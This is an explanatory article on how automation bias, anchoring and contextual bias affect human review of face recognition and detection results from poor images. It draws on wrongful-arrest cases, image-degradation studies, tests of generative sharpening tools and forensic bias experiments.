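# Automation bias and anchoring in human review of AI identifications from poor images

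## The review task and the words for its errors

Organisations often have a person review the results of face recognition systems, fingerprint databases and object detectors before anyone acts on them. To catch the machine's mistakes, the reviewer accepts or rejects its identification of a person or object, or declares the image inconclusive. Review is hardest when images are dark, blurred or partly hidden, and machines also do worse on these images. The machine's answer is often already on the screen when the reviewer first sees the image, sometimes beside a score or facts about the case. Psychologists have several names for the ways such information can distort judgement, including automation bias, anchoring, confirmation bias and contextual bias.

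The review failed in the case of Robert Dillon. In November 2023 police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, took a report that a man had tried to lure a girl under twelve out of a McDonald's. The following month a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran pictures of the suspect through a face recognition system, and the investigating officer noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. A deputy arrested him at home on 26 August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges that October, after his attorney produced evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*. The local television station News4JAX obtained video of the arrest and confirmed that the prosecution had ended (*Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO*, 2026),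 so Dillon's lawsuit is not the only source for either fact.

Much of the rest comes from the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), in which civil-liberties lawyers set out Dillon's side. Its claims are allegations, and the lawyers make some of them "upon information and belief", which means they think the claims are true but have no direct proof. They allege on this basis that an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen playing the security footage, that these photographs were used in the search instead of the footage itself, and that the sergeant never checked whether they were good enough. The lawyers write that the suspect's face in the photographs is low in resolution, partly in shadow and turned from the camera.

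The lawyers make other allegations without that reservation. They say the investigator telephoned Dillon, who denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A search of licence-plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime, and the restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer. The lawyers allege that the judge who signed the warrant was told none of this. The judge did learn of the 93 per cent figure and that the manager had picked Dillon from six photographs. Police had assembled those photographs around the machine's suggestion, so the manager's choice is doubtful corroboration. Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* reports that the Sheriff's Office said it could not comment on pending litigation.

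### Three forms of the task

In the simplest review task, the reviewer checks one pair of images. For example, a camera photographs a traveller at a gate, and the machine compares this probe image (the image of the person whose identity is in question) with the one stored photograph of the person the traveller claims to be. The machine returns "same person" or "different people", and the reviewer confirms or overrules the result.

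A search has no claimed identity to start from. The machine compares the probe image with every face in a database and returns a ranked list of the most similar ones, and the reviewer must pick one or none. At most one candidate is the right person, and if the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, however similar the faces look. The risk of a false match, the acceptance of two different people as one, grows with the size of the database. The Florida system held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU of Florida. A machine that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million would turn up, on average, about 38 wrong images in each search of that database. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that a search therefore needs a stricter cut-off than a pair check to give the same protection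 against false matches.

The wrong candidates that reach a reviewer are also hard to tell from the right person, because the machine passes on only faces it scores as similar. Edakoth and colleagues gave 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, without showing them any machine verdict. The volunteers caught some of the errors, but fewer of those that had passed a stricter cut-off.

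A review task can change form when one person passes a result to another. Dillon's name came out of a search, but his lawyers allege that the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many candidates the system had returned or how the others had scored. If so, the investigator had only one name and one score, and what had been a choice from a list looked to him like a pair check.

In an object alert, a camera system might draw a box around a dark shape in a man's hand and label it a handgun, and a guard has to confirm or dismiss the label. The guard has only a general idea of what handguns look like to compare the shape with, whereas a face reviewer has a second photograph, of a particular person. The box also draws guards' attention, so they may look less closely at the rest of the image than they would without the system.

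### What a similarity score measures

Police described the result in Dillon's case as a "93% match", and Reason reported it as 93 percent confidence. *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, called it a 93 percent similarity score, which is the only safe description of the three.

A face recognition system converts each image to a template, a string of numbers that describes the face, and computes a similarity score from how close two templates are. The manufacturer chooses the scale, which runs from 0 to 100 in some systems and from 0 to 1,000 in others. The operator sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score exceeds it. This procedure does not estimate the probability that the two images show the same person.

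To work out that probability from the score, a reviewer needs to know how often same-person pairs and different-person pairs score that high, and how likely a match was before the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of same-person pairs score 93 or more, and that one different-person pair in 100,000 does. At a border gate, where nearly all travellers carry their own passports, a score of 93 or more makes it almost certain that the traveller is the passport's owner. Suppose the same system is also used to search a database of a million people for a suspect who has an even chance of being in it. Each search returns, on average, about ten strangers and 0.45 true matches with scores of 93 or more. Over many searches, about 4 in every 100 faces with such scores belong to the right person.

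Poor images make the calculation even less reliable, because operators may know the machine's error rates only for good images. Edakoth and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds using high-quality passport-style photographs. A rate of one in 100,000 on such pictures does not predict the rate on a phone photograph of a screen.

### Four biases and one blurred face

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathology experts, divides the resulting errors into commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by adopting the machine's wrong answer, such as a verdict of "same person" on two faces whose ears plainly differ. An error of omission is missing something because the machine didn't flag it, as when a guard lets through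 a bag containing a knife because no box appeared on the screen.

A reviewer who knows that the system is right more often than she is has good reason to listen to it, so giving weight to the machine is not in itself a bias. Researchers can count cases of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong machine advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. A sensible reviewer can sometimes make either error.

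Anchoring is the pull of a value or answer seen early on the judgement made afterwards. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 and found that even an irrelevant number would do. Where answers are numbers, researchers often measure the pull of advice as a fraction, the "weight of advice":

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 20, is then advised 60, and settles on 40 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That is about the right weight for a reliable, independent adviser, so a positive weight shows influence but not necessarily a mistake.

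Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. Contextual bias occurs when case information that has no bearing on what the images show, such as the candidate's criminal record, influences an image comparison.

The differences are easier to see when the images stay the same. Suppose several groups of reviewers compare a blurred face from a street camera with a clear photograph of a different man, while a control group sees only the two images.

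- Some reviewers see the machine verdict "same person" beside the images. They notice that the hairline is wrong and accept the match all the same, which is automation bias.
- Others see no verdict, but their form asks whether they are more or less than 80 per cent sure that the faces match, and then asks for their own figure. If they answer higher than colleagues whose form has 20 in place of 80, the cause is anchoring.
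- A further group has decided at a glance that this is the man. Offered more frames, these reviewers enlarge the jaw, which agrees, and skip the ear, which does not. Confirmation bias works here through the choice of evidence.
- The remaining reviewers learn only that the man has convictions for robbery. If more of them accept the match than in the comparison group, that is contextual bias.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) separated two of these influences by giving 149 online participants one task with randomly assigned machine scores and another with randomly assigned biographies. The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they identified. In the biography task, participants most often misidentified the person described as having a criminal past.

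Outside the laboratory, these influences occur together. A reviewer who sees a machine's verdict first may defer to it because it came from a machine, anchor on it because it came early, and then look for evidence to confirm it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore treat anchoring on machine advice as a facet of automation bias and use one measure of reliance as a stand-in for both. Automation bias also overlaps with contextual bias. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants leaned towards the earlier answer of a fictional "super-recogniser", a person with an exceptional memory for faces. The researchers class this as contextual bias, but most would call it automation bias if the same answer had come from a program.

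The possible errors are also hard to tell apart in Dillon's case. He recalls the investigator telling him "I'm convinced it's you" on the day the 93 per cent score arrived. If his account is right, the officer may have been deferring to the software, holding on to the first number he saw, or defending a conclusion he had already reached when he compared the mugshot with the video. The allegations don't show which, and the remedies differ. Hiding the score would remove the number's influence, but it would do little for an officer who had made up his mind from the faces.

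### Hits, false matches and the line between them

It is easier to count a reviewer's errors than to identify their cause. The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that she accepts, and the false-match rate is the share of different-person pairs that she accepts. Engineers also use "false-match rate" for the machine's errors, so it matters whose rate is meant. Neither rate is informative alone, since a reviewer who accepts every pair has a perfect hit rate.

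Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, combines the two rates into two other quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well the reviewer tells matching from non-matching pairs, whatever her leaning towards either answer. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence she demands before she accepts a match. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-match rate)

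c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-match rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas are based on a model in which matching pairs look more alike to the reviewer, on average, than non-matching ones. Similarity varies along a bell curve of the same width for each kind of pair, and she accepts every pair above some cutoff. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a negative value means that she accepts readily.

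Here is an invented reviewer who first works alone and then with machine advice, which could affect her in either of two ways:

| Condition | Hit rate | False-match rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| With advice, accepting more readily | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| With advice, discriminating better | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The hit rate rises equally in both advised conditions, so someone who looked only at hits would call both an improvement. But in the middle row, the reviewer is no better at telling matches from non-matches than before. She has only lowered her threshold for declaring a match. In a queue of 100 pairs with 10 true matches, she would make about one more hit and about 13 more false matches.

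The formulas need yes-or-no answers, so a study must decide how to treat inconclusive ones. Edakoth and colleagues used a seven-point scale from certainty that the people are different to certainty that they are the same, with "I am not sure" in the middle. They drew the line between "different" and "same" at each of the six possible places and calculated both quantities each time. With very few pairs, the method fails when a rate is 0 or 100 per cent, because z is then infinite.

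Researchers studying machine advice have to use these measures to find out both whether the advice improves human judgement on average and what happens to that judgement when the machine is wrong. Advice can improve accuracy overall and still make some judgements worse. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the right side of a clinical cut-off crossed to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. That figure depends on how often the AI erred, and its errors were substantial on roughly half of these images.

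A better machine would make such reversals rarer but could also make them harder to notice. For example, a reviewer working alone might be right on 80 of 100 pairs, including 4 of the 5 that the machine gets wrong. With the machine's advice, she might be right on 90 of the 95 pairs it gets right, but on only 1 of the 5 it gets wrong. Her total would rise from 80 to 91, while the number of machine errors she catches would fall from four to one. This would look like a success if an experiment reported only the total, so researchers need to include enough wrong machine answers in their tests to score those cases separately.

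## Judging whether an image can support an identification

A reviewer first has to decide whether the probe image shows enough of the face to be worth comparing. The first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a face search, in Detroit, began with a surveillance image rated "poor". Michigan State Police still searched about 49 million photographs with it. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025), one of whose authors was an expert witness in the lawsuit, reports that two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Robert Williams came ninth on one list, but his current licence photograph, also in the database, was on neither. The analyst still found several features that Williams shared with the man in the poor image, and Williams became the lead.

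### What a poor image leaves out

In a low-resolution image, each pixel holds the average brightness of a patch of the face. Four neighbouring points with values of 12, 24, 36 and 48 average 30, and so do four points of 30 each, so a pixel of 30 cannot show whether the patch held the edge of a scar or plain skin. Many different faces would therefore give the same small image, and enlarging it only spreads the same values over more pixels.

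Motion blur averages light along the path the face moved while the shutter was open. If the movement is known exactly, software can undo part of the blur, but it cannot recover detail fainter than the sensor's noise. Compression saves space by discarding fine variation, which on a small face may include the shape of an eyelid. In darkness, the camera records different shades as nearly the same black, and brightening them later gives an even grey. If the head is turned or the person wears a mask, light from the far cheek or the mouth never reaches the camera.

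Specialists often measure the resolution of a face by the number of pixels between the pupils. Merino and colleagues cite American forensic guidance that face recognition systems work better with 64 to 128 pixels, and a European security camera standard that sets a minimum of 25. The count is only a rough guide, because a face with 100 pixels between the eyes can still be badly blurred.

### How damage changes the machine's errors

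Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, separately measured the effects of contrast, brightness, horizontal motion blur, head angle and resolution. They generated 50,000 faces of people who do not exist and drew a database of 167 from them, balanced by race and gender. They then used the open-source recognition model ArcFace to search the database with 167 degraded face images, 83 of which had a counterpart in it. ArcFace returned every face that passed the threshold its developers recommend. They ran the whole procedure 256 times with fresh samples.

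As the damage grew, the system missed more people who were in the database. Low resolution did the most harm, while blur, brightness and contrast did less, and head angle had a comparatively small effect. False alarms, meaning searches for someone not in the database that returned at least one candidate, were most frequent near full image quality and generally fell with damage, probably because damage also lowers strangers' similarity scores. At the chosen threshold, they were still much more common than misses. The researchers published these rates only as curves, and the order of the effects is more useful than any single value.

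In an earlier version of the same study, *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025), false positives appeared 20 times rarer than misses. The two versions count false positives differently. The earlier version divides wrong matches by all the comparisons that should have failed, so one stranger among 167 faces barely raises the rate. The later version counts the whole search as an error if it returns any stranger, which is closer to what a reviewer faces.

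Not every study finds fewer false alarms on worse images. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) found that blur or low resolution in the probe image can significantly increase false identifications. They looked at the candidate ranked first. Some face always ranks first, so if damage to the image lowers the right person's score, a stranger can rank first instead. Under a fixed threshold, the same damage may leave the list empty. The studies also used different databases and damaged the images in different ways, so the ranking may not explain the whole disagreement. An agency whose system always returns a list should not assume that poor images will lead to fewer wrong candidates.

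Error rates also differed across groups. In the 2026 experiment, false alarms were often more frequent for Black people, particularly Black women, and often least frequent for white men, though these gaps narrowed as damage increased. Misses were most frequent for white women under blur and altered contrast, for Black men in low brightness, and for Black and Asian people at low resolution, where the gaps widened as resolution fell. A single correction for "poor quality" would therefore be wrong for some groups.

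Synthetic faces let the researchers know the right answer in every search, but they make the task artificial. Each probe was a damaged copy of a generated picture, so the system never had to match photos of a person taken by different cameras or years apart. Software also produced the turned views by estimating what each face looked like from the side, and another program assigned the race and gender labels. Real footage is often dark, blurred and small at the same time, and police databases hold millions of faces, compared with 167 in the study. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that an officer could use their curves to look up an image's likely error rates, but this seems premature until someone has repeated the work with real images.

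### How damage changes the reviewer's errors

People often misidentify strangers even from good photographs. *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone* cites experiments in which observers tried to pick a target from ten clear, front-facing photographs and were right only 70 per cent of the time.

Merino and colleagues tested how well people match faces as resolution falls. They showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of mugshots, with one picture in each pair reduced until the eyes were between 30 and 5 pixels apart. They chose pairs of different men that ArcFace had scored as similar and pairs of the same man that it had scored as dissimilar. Participants had 15 seconds for each pair and could answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". The researchers scored certainty as full for "yes" or "no", half for either "probably"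 answer and zero for "unsure". They also ran the same pairs through ArcFace.

| Pixels between the eyes | Human accuracy | Human certainty | ArcFace accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points, but certainty fell by only 9. "Unsure" was an allowed answer and presumably counted as incorrect, so the lowest accuracy does not mean that people did worse than a coin toss. But for certainty to reach 70.7 per cent, at least that share of answers must have leaned one way or the other, so at most about 51 per cent of those answers were right. Participants also decided faster on the worst images, in about 4.5 seconds instead of 5.8.

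Between 30 and 10 pixels, the machine could still sort these pairs, but the people largely could not. An image in that range may be good enough to search with but too poor for a person to check the result, in which case human review offers little protection. The machine's figures come from only 64 pairs at each resolution, all evenly lit frontal mugshots, and it would probably do worse on images from a street camera.

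Training helps, but not with the worst images. Merino and colleagues summarise an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. The experts were right on 94 to 99 per cent of the best images and 45 to 54 per cent of the worst. Unlike the students in the mugshot test, they became much less certain as quality dropped. The same summary covers a study of video compression by Keval and Sasse, in which the accuracy of 80 untrained participants fell by between about 6 and 18 per cent as video quality dropped. On the worst footage, participants relied on the outline of the head and the hair, although hair is a poor guide to identity because a suspect can quickly cut it. They found the inner features particularly unclear on darker-skinned faces.

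### Detail that no camera recorded

Generative AI sharpening tools fill in a blurred face with guessed detail. They are trained on many photographs to reproduce what faces usually look like, and they draw a sharp face that fits the blur. A tool may add eyelashes and a crisp lip line to a face 20 pixels wide, but a face with different eyelashes would have fit just as well. Ordinary brightening, in contrast, applies one fixed rule to the recorded values, and another examiner can repeat it.

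Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, tested an extreme form of this guesswork. They had ChatGPT and Gemini draw the hidden part of each face in photographs of 91 US senators wearing masks, then compared the results with the senators' official portraits. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, two ordinary photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, and photographs of two different people averaged 0.04. The AI-completed faces averaged 0.41 against the portraits with ChatGPT and 0.38 with Gemini. At a threshold that falsely matches one in a million pairs of different people, about half of the completed faces did not match the senator's own portrait. A hundred attempts by ChatGPT on the same senator scored from 0.29 to 0.54, so the face a reviewer receives depends partly on which attempt somebody saved. The test did not measure how often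 such pictures lead to the wrong person.

Sharpened faces do not seem to help people much either. In an experiment reported in *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?* (2022), 135 volunteers tried to name 30 celebrities from faces reduced to 20 or 32 pixels across. Some versions had been upscaled with AI and others simply enlarged. The AI versions looked far better but were not considerably easier to recognise. Some of the researchers worked for a company that sells forensic image software. The result may not apply to reviewers, who compare strangers, because people can recognise familiar faces even in very bad pictures.

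Familiarity also lets viewers notice when the tool has gone wrong. In September 2025 an upscaled photograph of Donald Trump circulated with strange marks on the face, and PetaPixel's *Trump Photo Shows The Perils of AI Upscaling Tools* (2025) quotes a journalist who pointed to the mangled "USA" and flag on his hat. Viewers knew what the hat should look like, but a reviewer examining an unknown face has no such knowledge to check it against. The sharpened picture doesn't show which details were recorded and which were invented, so even if she knows that the software invented something, she can't tell which features to distrust.

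Searching with a picture that contains invented features makes matters worse, because the system returns people who resemble the picture, including those features. If the reviewer then compares a candidate with the same picture, the features will match because the system selected the candidate for that resemblance.

The best-documented recent case of a false name attached to an AI-generated face comes from Minneapolis. In January 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good there, and users of X asked the site's chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask. The resulting face spread together with the name Steve Grove. NPR (2026) reported that public anger fell on at least two men with no connection to the shooting: a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. According to PolitiFact, the shop owner lost his personal Facebook account, and Meta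 quickly denied his appeal. Cooper and Farid write that a reverse image search with the AI picture led to the publisher's name, but NPR found the name's origin unclear at the time.

A sharpened picture can also make people reject a correct identification. After the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Utah, shared a version of the suspect's photograph enhanced with Grok, calling it a "much clearer image". PolitiFact found that Grok's version showed a different person and turned the flag and eagle on his shirt into random shapes. Social media users then doubted that police had arrested the right man because his mugshot did not look like the enhanced picture.

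### Refuse, search or record "inconclusive"

*Best Practices for Photographic Comparison for All Disciplines*, from SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, tells examiners to start by judging whether the photographs are good enough, and says each discipline should define what follows if they are not. The check has to cover both photographs being compared, including any custody photograph. *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected* (Jacques, 2025) reports that Scotland's Biometrics Commissioner found a "sizeable proportion" of custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 were unsuitable for face searching.

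An agency can refuse to search with a poor probe image. King (2023), the expert witness in the Williams case, argues that this may be necessary for low-level crimes, to prevent wrongful arrests. But refusing loses real leads, because a machine may still find the right person from an image that a human cannot identify. Losing a lead is easier to accept for a stolen watch than for a missing child, so a single pixel cut-off for every case makes little sense.

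The agency can instead run the search and treat any result as a lead. SWGDE requires this for all results, even those from good images, and wants other investigation completed before any arrest. The search may produce a useful name, but calling it a lead, as happened with Williams, works only if everyone who later handles the case remembers how poor the image was.

Finding better footage is often the best solution, but it takes time and the recordings may no longer exist. Several poor frames can help, because each captures the face slightly differently. Ritchie, White and colleagues, in *Enhancing CCTV*, averaged multiple low-quality images of the same person and found that the averages improved identification in tests with 88 people and two computer systems. The method requires certainty that all the frames show the same person, as when they come from a continuous recording of someone crossing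 a shop. More pictures of the known person also help. In *Visual search performance in 'CCTV' and mobile phone-like video footage*, participants who had studied four photographs of someone judged more accurately whether that person appeared in a video than those who had studied one.

If none of this settles the matter, the reviewer can record "inconclusive". In a draft scale, OSAC, the American body that develops forensic standards, reserves the term for features that are equally probable whether the images show the same person or different people. A reviewer needs only one discrepancy that nothing can explain to exclude a candidate. A blurred image that is useless for accepting a candidate may therefore still be enough to rule him out, if it shows a large tattoo that he has never had. However, according to *Forensic Facial Comparison*, a review of the field, the scale that experts use in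 England and Wales requires them to reach a conclusion whatever the image quality.

An inconclusive answer gives an investigator nothing to act on, and a reviewer could overuse it to avoid hard decisions, but it is still worth recording. In an example from Forensic Focus' *When No Conclusion Can Be A Conclusion*, a police analyst claims that the man on a recording is the man under arrest, and a second expert who finds the same footage insufficient gives the court a reason to doubt that claim. The reviewer's note should state whether the features were evenly balanced or the image was too poor to compare, because only the second problem calls for better footage.

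Reviewers must always have access to the original image. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026) warns users to treat generative tools with "extreme caution" and requires them to compare any candidate with the unedited image. In one of its examples, a search using a security-camera picture returned the right person's mugshot with a low score. After the picture was sharpened with AI, the mugshot was no longer on the candidate list.

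Investigators should attach the exported video frame to the request, not a phone photograph of a screen like the ones alleged in Dillon's case. The review screen can first show that frame at its recorded size and have the reviewer judge its quality before any candidate appears, because expectations can influence the reviewer more when the image is poor. If investigators used a sharpened version for the search, the file should label it and name the tool, and the reviewer should not use it for the comparison.

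## What the reviewer knows before looking

A reviewer usually knows something about the case before she opens an image. The request may name the crime, or a colleague may have mentioned that the suspect confessed. A blurred face gives her much less to check her expectations against than a clear one does, and it can also lead her to a wrong first guess.

### Early guesses from a blurred picture

In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed adults pictures of common objects that came slowly into focus. Some viewers began with a severe blur and others with a medium or light one, but the focusing stopped at the same point for everyone. Viewers who began with the severe blur named the object less than a quarter of the time, while those who began with the light blur named it more than half the time. The extra, blurrier views made people worse at recognizing the object. In another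 experiment, viewers who watched pictures deteriorate from moderate to extreme blur did far better than those who watched them sharpen from extreme to moderate blur.

Bruner and Potter attributed this partly to wrong guesses. A viewer sees a dark shape, decides it is a dog, and then takes each new detail for part of a dog. She drops the guess only when the picture plainly contradicts it. Someone who starts with a less blurred picture has no wrong guess to drop. In 1994 Luo and Snodgrass proposed another explanation, "competitive activation", which does not require a conscious guess. On their account, the blurred picture calls up several similar objects in memory, and these compete with the right one. Telling reviewers not to guess might help if conscious guesses cause the delay, but if the competition is automatic, the remedy is a better first image.

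Psychologists have repeatedly found that seeing a blurred image first delays recognition. *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, a paper on the role of coarse detail in vision, cites similar results from 1946 and 1951, and says that early errors on degraded images have a lasting effect on recognition. Distance has the same effect as blur, so someone who first sees an object from 60 metres away has to come closer to identify it than someone who first sees it from 30. A guard watching a man walk towards a camera is in a similar position.

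In these experiments, people named objects, whereas a face reviewer compares two unfamiliar faces, so the effect may not be the same size. But showing her the clearest frame first takes little effort and spares her from stepping through the recording from its worst frames.

### When a prior expectation is legitimate

It is not always a mistake to expect a match. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines what someone knew beforehand with what the image shows:

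odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed resemblance would be if the images showed the same person than if they showed different people. A ratio of 1 means that the resemblance is equally probable in both cases, so the image doesn't change the odds of a match. If the chance of a match before the comparison is 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) and a clear image has a ratio of 100, the odds become 100 to 9, which is a chance of about 92 per cent. The table gives the results for another starting point and for a blurred image with a ratio of 2.

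| Chance of a match beforehand | After a clear image (ratio 100) | After a blurred image (ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 67% |

With the clear image, two reviewers whose initial estimates were far apart reach similar conclusions. With the blurred one, the first thinks the images probably show different people and the second thinks they probably show the same person, although neither has reasoned badly. If 50 per cent was a fair initial estimate, 67 per cent is the right conclusion. A reviewer who relies more on prior information when the image is poor is therefore not necessarily biased.

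A reviewer's reasoning goes wrong if her expectation of a match also changes how she reads the image. Suppose she starts at 50 per cent and, because she expects a match, treats a blurred image as if its likelihood ratio were 10. She ends at 91 per cent. She has counted the facts of the case twice, once in her starting estimate and again as resemblance that the image does not contain. Her starting estimate can also be wrong if she gives a weak clue too much weight or uses a fact that has no bearing on the chance of a match.

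This makes experiments on bias harder to interpret. A confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the fingerprint, so an examiner who is asked who left it might sensibly take the confession into account. But the confession cannot change the ridges, so if she finds more agreement between two prints after hearing about it, her expectation has affected how she reads the prints.

### Case information and forensic examiners

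Researchers often quote a figure from Itiel Dror and David Charlton (2006), who gave six fingerprint experts pairs of prints from real cases. The experts had judged the same pairs before but took them for new cases. Some pairs came with a story that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the experts changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements after hearing such stories.

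The 17 per cent represents four changed decisions out of the 24 made with a story. The experts also changed two of the 24 made without one, and a difference of two decisions could easily be chance. Fingerprint examiners also contradict themselves when nobody has told them anything new. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, cite a study in which experts who examined the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10 per cent of the time. Dror and Charlton's experiment is therefore better evidence that experts are inconsistent than of how much a confession or alibi sways them.

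A stronger suggestion had a larger effect. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) showed experts fingerprint pairs that the same experts had declared matches in past cases, this time implying that the prints came from a notorious false match by the FBI. Most of the experts contradicted their earlier identification. Only five took part, and the hint was unusually strong, so the result shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they do in ordinary casework.

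Stewart and Kukucka review two experiments with faces that come closer to measuring how people read an image, because participants had to judge likeness. Charman and colleagues (2009) showed mock investigators four suspects and a computer-made composite of the perpetrator's face. The investigators thought the composite looked most like whichever suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated, although the researchers had picked that suspect at random. Bressan and Dal Martello (2002) showed people photographs of an adult and a child. People who believed the two were related saw more resemblance between them, and this belief affected the ratings more than actual relatedness did.

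Eyewitness evidence and family relationships don't change how similar two photographs are, so these results are hard to defend as a sensible use of context. They don't prove that the faces looked different to the participants, since some people may have reasoned that relatives ought to look alike and adjusted their ratings to fit. A reviewer who did the same would still be reporting case information as though she had seen it in the image.

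This influence seems to be stronger when comparisons are difficult. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which case information had a stronger effect on difficult fingerprints than on easier ones, on distorted or incomplete bitemarks than on pristine ones, and on inconclusive polygraph charts than on conclusive ones. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which the prior has more effect on the conclusion when the evidence is weak.

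The evidence for faces is less clear. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, 195 online participants watched five-second corridor videos, read a supposed super-recogniser's conclusion about each one, and then decided whether a photograph showed the person in the video. Half the participants saw the videos at 640 by 480 pixels and half at 192 by 144. Those who saw the larger videos were right about 85 per cent of the time when the planted conclusion was right and 79 per cent when it was wrong. For the smaller videos, the figures were 82 and 72 per cent. The gap was wider at low resolution, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The smaller videos lowered accuracy only slightly, so the experiment was a mild test of the effect of poor footage.

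The direction of the false statement also mattered. When the photograph showed the person in the video, participants missed more matches if they were told it did not than if they were told nothing. When it showed someone else, telling participants that it matched did not significantly increase false matches. Participants with a better memory for faces were no less affected, although only one scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser.

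Professional experience does not seem to protect people from bias either. In the only direct comparison that Stewart and Kukucka found, biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected undergraduates when both assessed a mock crime scene.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American forces were looking for another attacker. Intelligence had led them to expect a white Toyota Corolla, and drones followed one through the city for about eight hours. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. When he and his colleagues loaded containers into the car, the people watching thought the containers held explosives, but the contents were apparently water. A drone strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

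The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the law. He also said that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss for someone watching live. He recommended, among other things, procedures to counter confirmation bias in the teams that carry out strikes.

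The likelihood ratio helps explain how hours of watching could make such a mistake worse. A man loading heavy containers into a car looks much the same from the air whether they hold water or explosives, so the ratio is close to 1 and the sight should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Multiplying the ratios from ten such observations still gives about 1. But people who already believe they are following a bomber can count each observation as further support and may feel more certain as the footage accumulates.

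### Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded

The false match that Dror and his colleagues used in their experiment also came from examiners reading a poor trace with a suspect in mind. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, senior FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon, but it was not his. They had found Mayfield's print through a database search and compared the two prints without first analysing each one alone. According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, they also knew that he was on an FBI watch list, and the examiners who checked the result knew what the first examiner had concluded.

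The Justice Department's inspector general found that confirmation bias played a part and that the side-by-side method probably encouraged circular reasoning. An examiner who has just seen a ridge ending in the clear print may look for it in the smudged one, interpret a faint mark as that ending, and then count it as a point of agreement. *Biased and Biasing* describes how the FBI laboratory moved towards a linear approach, partly in response to these findings.

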